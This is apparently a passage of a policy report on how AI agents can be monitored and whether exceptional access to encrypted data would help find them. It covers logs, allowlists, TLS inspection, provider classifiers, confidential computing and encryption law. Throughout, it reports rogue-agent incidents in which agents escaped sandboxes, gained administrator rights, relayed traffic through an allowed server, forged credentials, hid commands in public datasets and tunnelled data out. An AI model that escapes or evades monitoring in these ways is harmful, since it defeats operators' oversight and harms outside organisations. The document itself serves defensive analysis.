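Other sites show Tor visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. Shadbeh and colleagues had to exclude pages that did this repeatedly. These puzzles delay every legitimate visitor, and they are probably a weaker barrier to a capable AI agent than to a simple script.

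Neither approach works well against residential proxies, because no public list identifies the homes involved. A site that blocks one of these IP addresses also blocks the household, which may not know that anyone else is using its connection. Carriers often reassign home IP addresses, so the block may later affect a different customer.

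## Can agents be watched at their own machine, the model provider or the destination without weakening encryption?

The agent's own machine, the model provider and the destination service can all keep readable records without weakening encryption for anyone else. But they usually have different owners, each of whom sees only part of what the agent does.

### Records on the agent's own machine

An operator can keep two kinds of log. A process log comes from the operating system or security software, and lists the programs that ran, the files they changed and the connections they opened. A tool-call log comes from the agent program, and lists each command the model requested and its result. The tool-call log is usually better for working out why an agent did something, because it is stored with the conversation that led to the command. The process log can fill gaps. For example, if an agent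 starts a long script, the tool-call log may contain only the command that launched it, while the process log lists every program the script ran.

An agent that takes control of its machine may be able to tamper with both. OpenAI's technical report describes one agent that gained full administrator rights over the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and a second that did the same later that night. Logs are therefore safer on a separate system. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to send them to one that defenders watch and protect from tampering.

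According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging so that the logs are usable when an attack comes. OpenAI is adding sensors to its machines to detect unusual activity, and tripwires, which are decoys placed to catch an intruder. A tripwire should raise few false alarms, because a harmless job has little reason to touch it.

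All of this depends on the operator knowing that the machine runs an agent. Canale and Soulis built their Windows detector to find undeclared agents, but it scans once an hour, and it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. Some coding agents run entirely in a vendor's cloud and leave no trace on the employee's laptop, and a criminal who runs an agent controls its logs.

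### Limits on outgoing connections

Operators can also restrict where an agent connects by using a firewall to block every destination that isn't on an allowlist. The firewall needs only addresses or names, so nobody has to decrypt the traffic.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommended this with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the voluntary document the federal government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which companies test models. The document came after Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said that summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations.

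The document from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly about rogue agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed those. They advise developers to give agents only the access their tasks require, to use a strict allowlist where possible, and to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. They single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run an unmonitored model. They do not say that the gateway must decrypt traffic, so an operator could presumably follow the recommendation by recording only destinations and volumes.

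Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best-documented incidents, have both moved in this direction. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It asks outside testers to allow only one connection, to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. For high-risk work, OpenAI now enforces its restrictions both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

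The July incident shows why one layer was not enough. OpenAI's controls on outgoing connections blocked the second agent when it first tried to reach the internet. The agent then exploited a flaw in the internal package server, which it was allowed to use, and that server relayed its requests to the outside. A flaw in any allowed service can therefore weaken an allowlist. OpenAI has since removed the package server from that research environment.

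An operator can also have a central service fetch pages for the agent. The agent sends its request to the service, so the operator gets a readable record without interfering with anyone's TLS connection. OpenAI had such a service, called WebCache. On 26 May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials, and then set up a relay there. OpenAI's chronology dates these steps to the minute, partly from WebCache's log. So OpenAI had good visibility of this traffic some six weeks before the break-in, although it has found no evidence that the two episodes were connected.

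Strict limits suit a test cluster much better than an office assistant that looks things up on the web, because an allowlist gives less protection the more sites it has to include.

### TLS inspection

A company that wants to read its agents' traffic at the gateway first installs its own root certificate on its machines, so that they trust any certificate the gateway issues. When an agent connects to a model provider, the gateway answers in the provider's place, decrypts and checks the traffic, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider.

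The gateway can then read prompts and replies even if the agent keeps no log. It still misses laptops that connect from elsewhere, tunnels that use other protocols such as SSH, and the contents of files that the agent encrypts before sending. Some programs don't accept the company's certificate, so the company must either block them or let their traffic through unread.

With older versions of TLS, a company could often give its monitoring equipment a copy of a server's private key to decrypt recorded traffic without intercepting the connection. TLS 1.3 uses fresh keys for each connection, so the server's long-term key can no longer decrypt the recording. A NIST practice guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, demonstrates replacements, such as having servers share short-lived keys with a monitoring system or send it the keys to individual sessions.

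These replacements work when the company controls the server, such as an internal database that an agent uses. A model provider will not give the company its keys, so monitoring that connection still requires a gateway in the middle or a log from the agent's side.

The NSA warned about such gateways in *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection* (2019). An inspection gateway holds the decrypted traffic of everyone behind it, including passwords, so it is a valuable target for attackers and insiders can abuse it. It can also issue certificates that the company's machines trust, so anyone who takes it over can impersonate other sites to those machines. A badly configured gateway may also use weaker encryption on the outer connection than the user's own program would have chosen. The NSA advised organisations to decrypt traffic only once within their networks to avoid multiplying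 these risks.

Capable agents make that warning more pressing. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials and forged their own with it. An inspection gateway would be a similarly valuable target because it also holds a key that other machines trust.

When a company runs an agent itself, the tool-call log should contain most of the text that TLS inspection would reveal, at less risk. TLS inspection adds the most when employees use unapproved agents whose logs the company does not have. Even then, the company has to weigh a clearer view of those agents against the risk of having everyone's passwords in one place.

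### What the model provider can check

A model provider can compare conversations across all its customers and notice patterns that no single customer could see. It can also intervene, because the agent waits for the provider's reply at every step of its loop.

Anthropic's public models run with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work, such as malware development. After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier for tests of its own models. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

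Anthropic modified this classifier for use in reinforcement learning. If training penalised a model whenever the classifier caught it, the model could learn to escape without being caught. The company says it designed the changes to avoid rewarding this. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments were still paused while it worked on an updated version.

OpenAI has a comparable system, called auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. A second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on recordings from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also reports that its ordinary misuse filter would have flagged the risky replies in the hacking test if it had been on.

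These results are encouraging about recall. However, OpenAI tested the system on runs it already knew were bad, so the experiments do not show how often auto-review stops an agent doing honest work.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reports both kinds of error for an earlier system, which was built to stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons such as chemical ones. In a test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, the share of successful tricks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. That may be tolerable when the only consequence is a refused answer, but it would swamp the staff if each flag led to an investigation. The figures are for chatbot answers, so they may not apply to agents.

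Providers rely heavily on machines for this work because of the volume of text. Anthropic's search of old transcripts left 9.2 million to review, which would take one person roughly 80 years of full-time work at a minute each. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. According to Johnson, the October guidance cautions against relying on AI systems alone.

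Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. OpenAI's new procedure is meant to reduce such errors. Its chain-of-thought monitors page staff at any hour about the most severe cases, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, staff took more than five hours to begin pausing the activity.

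None of this helps with activity the monitors do not cover. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on coding agents used inside the company, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research tests. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

A provider can also fail to detect misuse that a person spreads across several accounts or providers. Each provider then receives only some of the requests, which may look harmless on their own.

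### What the destination can check

A destination service's logs can show which account made a request and what the server returned. The service's operators do not need to see the agent's instructions to detect someone copying a private database.

The destination may have trouble telling an agent from a customer. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working credentials in a public dataset, all belonging to Hugging Face users. A request with a valid credential looks legitimate unless the account suddenly behaves differently.

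An agent's work can also pass through several services, so that no single operator sees all of it. OpenAI's agents stored files in somebody's account at one company, sent requests through a website that takes screenshots of other sites, and relayed traffic through a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They controlled the machines they had compromised at Hugging Face partly by leaving commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Each operator could in principle have read its share of the activity, but would have had to recognise it among its ordinary traffic.

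CISA advises organisations facing agents directed by criminals or states. It describes attackers using agentic offensive frameworks (ready-made software in which AI agents automate stages of an attack) and reports numerous incidents at US government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is abnormal for the machine sending it, which can be detected from metadata alone.

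According to CISA, these frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the techniques that attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit. Existing defences should therefore still work, if staff can keep up. The NSA checked basic measures, such as software updates and stronger log-ins, against attack plans written by AI, and reports in its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) that they held up. But a detector tuned to bursts of activity would be less useful against an agent that worked slowly, and a small organisation may have nobody to watch the alerts.

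Information from the destination is most useful when it reaches the agent's operator. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up a channel for affected outsiders to report suspected incidents. Such a channel only helps outsiders who have some idea whose agent was involved, and Hugging Face at first did not.

### Models with no provider watching

Open-weight models are free to download, and when someone runs one on private hardware, its developer cannot see how it is used or block its tool calls.

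Encryption has little to do with this gap. A government that could decrypt every connection on the internet would still not see an exchange between an agent and a model on the same computer. It might see the commands the agent sent to a victim, but the victim can already read those.

The gap is smaller when people run open-weight models on rented servers. Canale and Soulis list several companies that host such models for customers, and these companies could monitor use as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that only rents out bare machines has more limited information, such as the customer's account and how heavily the processors are used.

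Rogue agents could create a similar gap inside a developer's own systems. An agent that copied its weights to another machine, or called a model through an unmonitored route, would leave no transcript where staff expected one. This is presumably why the October guidance singles out those channels. But private models also have legitimate uses. Hugging Face's investigators needed one when commercial models refused to process the attack logs.

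### Services built so that the provider can't look

Confidential inference gives a hosted model some of the privacy of a local one. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off area of a processor whose memory the rest of the server cannot read. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a server normally has to decrypt data to do anything useful with it, and that techniques for computing on encrypted data still take a lot of computing power. A TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

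Before sending anything, the user's device asks the TEE for proof of what software it is running. The chip computes a short code from that software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The device checks the code against a published list. If the code is on the list, the device encrypts the conversation with a key that only the TEE can use. The model runs inside the TEE, and the reply comes back encrypted.

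Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute on this general principle in 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in 2025. Meta's version, Private Processing, serves AI features in WhatsApp and a newer service, Incognito Chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Private Processing's hardware, which combines AMD processors with Nvidia graphics chips. The design is meant to keep out the server's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, and Meta's administrators.

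Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messenger Signal, has made a blunt case for such services. He runs Confer, a chat service whose conversations only the user can read. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a conversation in which he said that AI companies look for misuse by scoring everything users do and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He thinks this is becoming the largest and most efficient surveillance system in history. He also said that people confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, when the conversation is really "a huge group chat".

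Stored conversations are at risk even when the provider means well. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example of how litigation could expose intimate fragments of millions of people's chats. Someone who fears exposure may also never ask about a worrying symptom, a harm that no log would show.

The hardware does not always provide this protection. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit any input left out of the chip's measurement. Several attacks that researchers published in 2025 required physical access to the server, which is hard for an outsider to get but which the provider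 already has.

In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. In it, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast protected hardware (TEEs) with end-to-end encryption, which helps give a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read a message. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but question whether a TEE solves the problem for features that need a company's server. In the earlier *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg called the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and argued that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should run it locally.

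These critics worry that the provider may still be able to look. But if the protection works, a team hunting for harmful agents would lose the account patterns that helped Anthropic find the espionage campaign and the stored transcripts in which Anthropic later found its own rogue agents. Microsoft similarly says in its guidance on AI incidents that privacy-by-design defaults limit the records available for forensic investigation.

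The loss may be modest for now, because many of these services answer questions or summarise messages and do not let a model run commands. Incognito Chat handles only text. The loss could grow if outside developers build agents on protected hardware. In *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, Barczentewicz supports opening Apple's private models to developers and argues that this would add little risk to users' data. If an agent built this way were misused, no provider would be reading its conversation, but its activity would be as visible as before on the machine it ran on and to the services it contacted.

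### Safety checks inside the protected hardware

A provider could keep some control by running its classifier inside the TEE, next to the model, where it could read the plaintext and stop a tool call without any person seeing the conversation. The parts already exist separately, since Anthropic's escape classifier blocks actions without waiting for a human and Meta's system runs models in protected hardware. Public evidence does not yet show how accurate the combination would be at stopping harmful agents.

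In November 2025, OpenAI said it was working towards encrypting ChatGPT conversations so that even OpenAI could not read them. Under the plan, automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to life or cybersecurity threats, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

If the classifier can only refuse requests, the conversation stays private, but nobody learns that an attack was under way and the attacker can try again. If it can also send an alert outside the hardware, the provider can close the account or warn a victim, but users have to trust the rule that decides which conversations are disclosed. The chip can prove which classifier is running, but not that it flags only what the provider says it flags, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to establish by inspection. False positives would also do more harm with alerts, since each one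 could expose a private conversation to a stranger.

Marlinspike would rather watch the models than the users. He suggests that laboratories train narrow models, each to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general ones. When the interviewer, Tyler Cowen, brought up the Hugging Face breach and asked whether AI watching AI really counts as a safeguard, Marlinspike said it does.

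This approach seems to work better against rogue agents than misused ones. A lab can test whether a model tends to break out of sandboxes without reading customers' chats. But a person can direct a model with no such tendency to write an attack one innocent-looking piece at a time, and the evidence is in that person's requests.

### Agents that can read private messages

An agent on a phone or laptop can also undermine end-to-end encryption. Messages are decrypted before they appear on the recipient's screen, so an assistant with permission to read the screen can read them too. Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini now have features that do this, for instance to add an event from a chat to the calendar. Shelton's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in that connects ChatGPT's desktop app to the user's Apple Messages.

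Signal responded in November 2026 by blocking Apple's and Google's assistants from its chats, as Cluley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomes this default protection as a useful new barrier. EFF wants device makers to go further and keep system-level AI out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. In *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, Reuter (2026) considers the problem too fundamental for Signal's measures to solve.

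A messaging app depends on the operating system to enforce its restrictions, and an agent that has taken control of the device may not be bound by them. Such an agent could read or send messages however strong the encryption is.

Monitoring the agent can then spread the messages further. If an assistant sends a chat to a hosted model to summarise it, the provider receives the text, and copies may end up in a tool-call log or a transcript. A reviewer who later opens those records to look for a misbehaving agent will be able to read the chat too. The other people in the conversation may not know that an agent was involved. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether users can protect a conversation at all when the person at the other end has switched on an assistant. Signal's default helps because it covers both phones until one of the owners turns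 it off.

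## Would exceptional access to encrypted data help find agents?

Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data under a legal order. Police forces and intelligence agencies, which usually call it lawful access, have asked for it in various forms since the early 1990s. They had terrorists, drug traffickers and child abusers in mind, so every proposal rests on assumptions about how people communicate, and some of those assumptions fit agents badly.

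### Four proposals and the objections to them

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the NSA. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key $K$, split into two parts so that

$$K = K_1 \oplus K_2$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means combining two strings of bits, and $K$ is split so that neither part alone reveals anything about it. Two government agencies would each hold one part. At the start of a call, the phone sent a short field containing the chip's serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with $K$. Police with a wiretap order could read the serial number, get the two parts from the agencies and decrypt the call.

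Users of the Clipper chip had to trust an algorithm that the government kept secret and let the government hold a copy of every key. Anyone who disliked this could encrypt email with PGP, free software available since 1991. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip checked the law enforcement access field with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that the escrowed keys could not decrypt. The government had largely given up on Clipper by 1996.

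The FBI's director, James Comey, revived the dispute in October 2014. Apple had just released an iPhone operating system that locked the phone's contents with the user's passcode, so Apple could no longer open a phone for the police. Comey warned that the FBI was "going dark" because it could not intercept some messages in transit or read some of the devices it had seized. He asked companies and Congress for a solution but didn't offer a design.

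In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, two months earlier. Apple was to write software that would stop the phone from erasing itself after ten wrong guesses, so that investigators could use a computer to try every passcode. Apple refused, arguing that the software could be adapted to open other phones and that other police forces and governments would soon ask for it. The court never settled the dispute, because the FBI paid an outside company to open the phone.

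Two later disclosures weakened the FBI's case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical units had not tried all their options before the bureau told the court that it needed Apple's help. That year the FBI also admitted that it had badly overcounted the phones it could not open. It had claimed almost 7,800, but the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

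Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a different approach in November 2018. A messaging company runs the directory that tells each phone which devices belong to which user, and the phone encrypts each message for every device listed for the recipient. Levy and Robinson suggested that the company could add a police device to a suspect's conversation and suppress the notice that someone had joined. Nobody would have to break the encryption, because the conversation would have an extra "end".

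In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected in an open letter. End-to-end encryption is useful only if users know whose keys they are encrypting to. The company would have to give every user an app that could hide a participant, though the police would use that ability on only a few. The signatories thought users would stop trusting the service and perhaps stop installing its security updates.

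The fourth proposal is to check content on the user's device before encryption. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would compute a short code from each photo being uploaded to its iCloud storage service and compare it with codes for known images of child abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would be able to decrypt and review the matching photos. Within weeks, researchers produced harmless images whose codes matched those of other images. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

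Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) published the main case against such scanning, *Bugs in Our Pockets*, that October. They argued that the scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices, and that a government could later add other material to the list. Child protection groups disagree. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy.

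### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) is still the standard technical argument against exceptional access. Its 15 authors, again led by Harold Abelson of MIT, include several who had written a similar paper against key escrow in 1997. They ask what an engineer would have to build to give governments what they say they want, which is access to readable data on demand, without the user's knowledge, across many kinds of product.

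Modern protocols create a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. This practice, called forward secrecy, prevents a thief who steals a key today from reading last year's messages. If the authorities must be able to decrypt recorded traffic, someone has to keep those keys or store a copy of each one encrypted with a long-term key, and a single theft could then expose years of messages.

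Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An official given the key to read a conversation could therefore forge parts of it, which is a problem if the conversation is meant to be evidence.

An access system would also be complex, because it would have to work with a very large number of products and with thousands of police forces. Security engineers find that flaws tend to appear where features interact. Testing would be harder than usual, because the system would have to work without the user noticing and outsiders could not easily examine it.

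Someone also has to hold the keys, and whoever does, whether a company, a police force or a separate body, becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The paper appeared weeks after the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen millions of its personnel records.

If a company based in California builds exceptional access to encrypted data for the FBI, Britain, India and China can demand it too, and the company has no technical way to limit that access to governments with decent courts. Abelson and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes exceptional access should publish a specification detailed enough for others to test for weaknesses.

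This argument is strongest against a general requirement to keep keys for messages in transit, and weaker against an order like the one in the San Bernardino case, where the police had to have the phone in their possession, although Apple's worry about repeated demands remains. It does not prove that safe access is impossible, or estimate how likely or how harmful a failure would be.

### What law enforcement says in reply

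William Barr, then US attorney general, gave the most direct answer in a 2019 speech. He argued that no product is perfectly secure and that companies trade security against other goals all the time. If customers are already protected from 99% of foreseeable threats, he said, using the figures only as an illustration, society should not leave far more crimes unsolved to reach 99.5%. Abelson and colleagues would dispute that the loss of security would be so small, since they expect it to be large. Nobody has measured it.

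Existing practice gives Barr's side some support. Apple's strongest protection for iCloud, Advanced Data Protection, is optional. For customers who leave it off, Apple holds the keys to most of their stored data and can hand that data over under a legal order. Apple has kept keys for an enormous number of people for years, and its customers have mostly accepted this. But they could also turn on the stronger protection, and an access mandate would remove that choice.

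British ministers rely on a comparison with physical searches. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who pointed out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and said that the online world is no different. The comparison supports the principle that a court may override privacy, but it leaves out the engineering problem. Unlike a search of one house, exceptional access requires changing the security that protects every other user.

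Police also say that the alternatives to exceptional access are poor. The European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025) reports that authorities in some member states decrypt stored data in only 15% to 20% of attempts, against more than 66% in others. Commercial tools for opening phones are expensive and soon out of date. They also often exploit flaws in the devices, so police who lack exceptional access have a reason to want some flaws left unfixed. The Commission concedes that exploiting flaws can conflict with its aim of keeping products secure.

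The Commission's most quoted figure, that about 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence, does not show how many investigations fail because of encryption. It dates from a 2018 document and covers all electronic evidence, most of which may be readable.

The EncroChat case is better evidence of the value of reading messages. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that organised crime groups used widely, and in 2020 a French and Dutch team intercepted millions of messages on the network as they were sent. The operation led to more than 6,500 arrests and the seizure of close to €900 million. But the case is much weaker evidence for a mandate to build in access, because the investigators got in by hacking the network. The police had also already singled out EncroChat as a target.

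### The law in early December 2026

The EU is still looking for a design for exceptional access. In 2024 a High-Level Group on police access to data made 42 recommendations, including "lawful access by design" for some technologies. The group also warned against asking industry to weaken encryption for all users of a service. In its 2025 roadmap, the Commission tried to satisfy both by asking an expert group to look for technical solutions that give police access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

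The European Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption by the second quarter of 2026. On its encryption information page, the Commission describes the roadmap as future work and says its measures so far do not limit or weaken encryption in any way. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, called the High-Level Group's report well argued but written strictly from a police perspective, offering a "magic bullet" instead of concrete solutions. In *Technical experts call on Virkkunen for a seat on the table*, the digital rights network EDRi, together with 39 organisations and 43 experts, asked the Commission to include independent technologists and civil society in the work.

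The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a child-abuse regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, could have required services to scan encrypted messages. By June 2026, negotiators for the Commission, the member states and the Parliament had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content. An interim regulation adopted in July also excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, but lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028.

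The remaining argument is about whom to scan. The member states want to let services choose whether to scan all users, while the Parliament prefers mandatory scanning of suspects (Meister 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the regulation, reports that a negotiating round at the end of September produced no deal (Breyer 2026, *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*). Ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate on 2 December, and the next round is set for 8 December. Just before the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

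Britain has gone further than the EU by using a power it already had. It gave Apple a technical capability notice concerning iCloud. Such a notice orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. iCloud's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025, and they still cannot turn it on.

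The government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and by August 2026 Apple was challenging the narrower version (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the notice exists, ruling that the government had not shown that confirming it would harm national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It should hear that question in the first half of 2027, though the parties were still working out the arrangements in late November (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

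Canada is close to passing Bill C-22, which would let the government require communications providers to build capabilities that help the police, and to retain metadata. The Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House of Commons with modest amendments. Before the vote, senators rejected a proposal to prevent anyone from using this part of the bill to make a provider decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. Senator Tony Dean opposed the safeguard, arguing that it would erode powers police need and that it was redundant because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. *I Obviously Believe It Can*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2026), records that a colleague asked Dean how it could be both, and that Dean replied that he obviously believed it could.

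Under the bill, a provider need not comply if doing so would introduce a systemic vulnerability, and an independent Intelligence Commissioner must approve ministerial orders. Canada's public safety minister has described breaking encryption as off limits except for a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances. Geist (2026) notes in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that neither side accepts this as a compromise. Police say the encryption clauses give them little they could not already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say they put every user at risk. Signal has told both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than weaken its service.

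Supporters of the bill cite the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which has required US telephone carriers to make wiretaps possible since 1994. But as Geist points out, CALEA excludes electronic messaging services. The Canadian bill therefore applies borrowed language to companies that Congress left out. Attempts to extend the American rules have had little success. The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which three Republican senators introduced in 2020, would have required many device makers and services to be able to decrypt data under a warrant, but it expired without a vote. The STOP CSAM Act would act less directly, by letting victims of child abuse sue providers, which critics fear would discourage encryption. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version in June 2025.

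### A known suspect, a willing provider and a loyal user

The case for access rests on three assumptions: the police know whom they are interested in, a company can open that person's data when ordered to, and the person keeps using that company's service. The analysis below checks these assumptions, which come from the older debate, against the published incidents. It relies on analogy because no government has reported the result of using such a power on an agent.

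| Proposal | What investigators need first | What they might learn about an agent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | A message sent with an escrowed product | The content of recorded messages, including older ones | Agents that encrypt with other software |
| Opening a seized device | The device itself | Prompts, logs and files from an agent that ran there | Agents in the cloud; deleted logs |
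| Silent participant | A named account on a messaging service | Later messages between a suspect and an agent or accomplice | Everything sent before the police device joined |
| Scanning on the device | A list or description of forbidden content, but no suspect | A match with known material | New text; programs without the scanner |

All three assumptions hold reasonably well when a person directs an agent through mainstream services. Suppose the police suspect two people of running an extortion scheme with a coding agent. They cannot tell from the attack traffic who instructed the agent, but they may be able to tell from the suspects' messages to each other. This evidence matters more for agents than for ordinary hacking tools, because an agent that attacks may be either misused or rogue, depending on whether someone told it to. A suspect could claim that the agent acted on its own, and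 a message sent before the attack could settle the question.

Access could also help after an attack. An agent that ran on a suspect's laptop may have left its prompts and tool calls on an encrypted disk. Opening the disk would give investigators the same kind of record that OpenAI and Anthropic used to reconstruct their incidents. The objections in *Keys Under Doormats* are weakest in this case, where the police have the device and plenty of time. A silent participant would be much less useful, because the conversation that launched the attack is already over.

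Even in these cases, investigators should often find what they need without exceptional access. When an agent uses a hosted model over ordinary TLS, the model provider can read the conversation, and investigators can obtain whatever the provider has kept with an ordinary legal order. The same is true of most storage services, code repositories and cloud machines. Exceptional access helps only when the provider has designed its service so that it cannot read the data.

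Exceptional access helps investigate an agent that someone has already found. The case for using it to find agents fails most clearly because it requires a known suspect. For several days in July, Hugging Face had a detailed log of its attacker's actions but did not know whose agent it was, so a judge would have had no account to name in a warrant. Investigators also need to know which conversation a silent participant should join or which escrowed key to request.

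Scanning avoids this problem because it checks everyone. Matching works for child-abuse images because the same files circulate for years and a child protection body can keep a list of them, but an agent's messages are usually new. A scanner would therefore need a classifier that recognises harmful instructions in general, and it would have the same trouble with rare events as traffic analysis. If a service carried a billion messages a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a million, it would expose about 1,000 innocent messages every day. An agent could also use a program that doesn't contain the scanner.

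The second assumption, that a provider can comply, fails for the software that agents have used to hide things. At least three published incidents involved encryption beyond ordinary TLS. ROME opened an SSH tunnel at Alibaba, an agent in the British institute's test sent data through Tor, and one of OpenAI's agents encrypted an archive before uploading it. No service provider holds a master key to any of these. A government could order programmers in its own country to change the next version of a free tool, but the old version and its source code would remain available everywhere else. In all three cases, the organisation running the agent had its own record of what the agent did, so it didn't need a key.

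Levy and Robinson defended the third assumption in their 2018 essay. As Martin recalls, they argued that criminals would not simply switch to another service, even though the details of any access scheme would probably become public. The record since then partly supports them. According to the High-Level Group, many groups moved back to ordinary encrypted messaging apps after police had broken up several dedicated criminal networks. But those apps are hard to intercept, so the move doesn't show that criminals would stay if the apps had built-in access. Even so, people have reasons to tolerate some risk, since their contacts are on the popular app and changing everyone's habits is tedious.

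An agent has fewer reasons than a person to stay on a popular messaging service. It doesn't need to use WhatsApp to reach friends, and a capable agent can install an encryption program in seconds or write one. OpenAI's agents turned a package server into a message board and left commands in a public dataset, neither of which was a messaging service in the sense that lawmakers have in mind. However, those agents wrote many of their notes in plain text. An agent that has no reason to expect surveillance may not bother to hide, though we can only guess whether future agents would. A person who misuses an agent may well stay with a large model provider, because only a few large companies offer the strongest models. That would help the police mainly at the provider, where they could usually get the conversation without breaking any encryption.

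Legal orders for data can also be too slow. The EU's e-evidence regulation of 2023 gives a provider ten days to hand over data, or eight hours in an emergency. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters. An emergency order could in theory have produced data before they finished, but only if somebody had known at the start where to send it.

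### Where access might matter more in future

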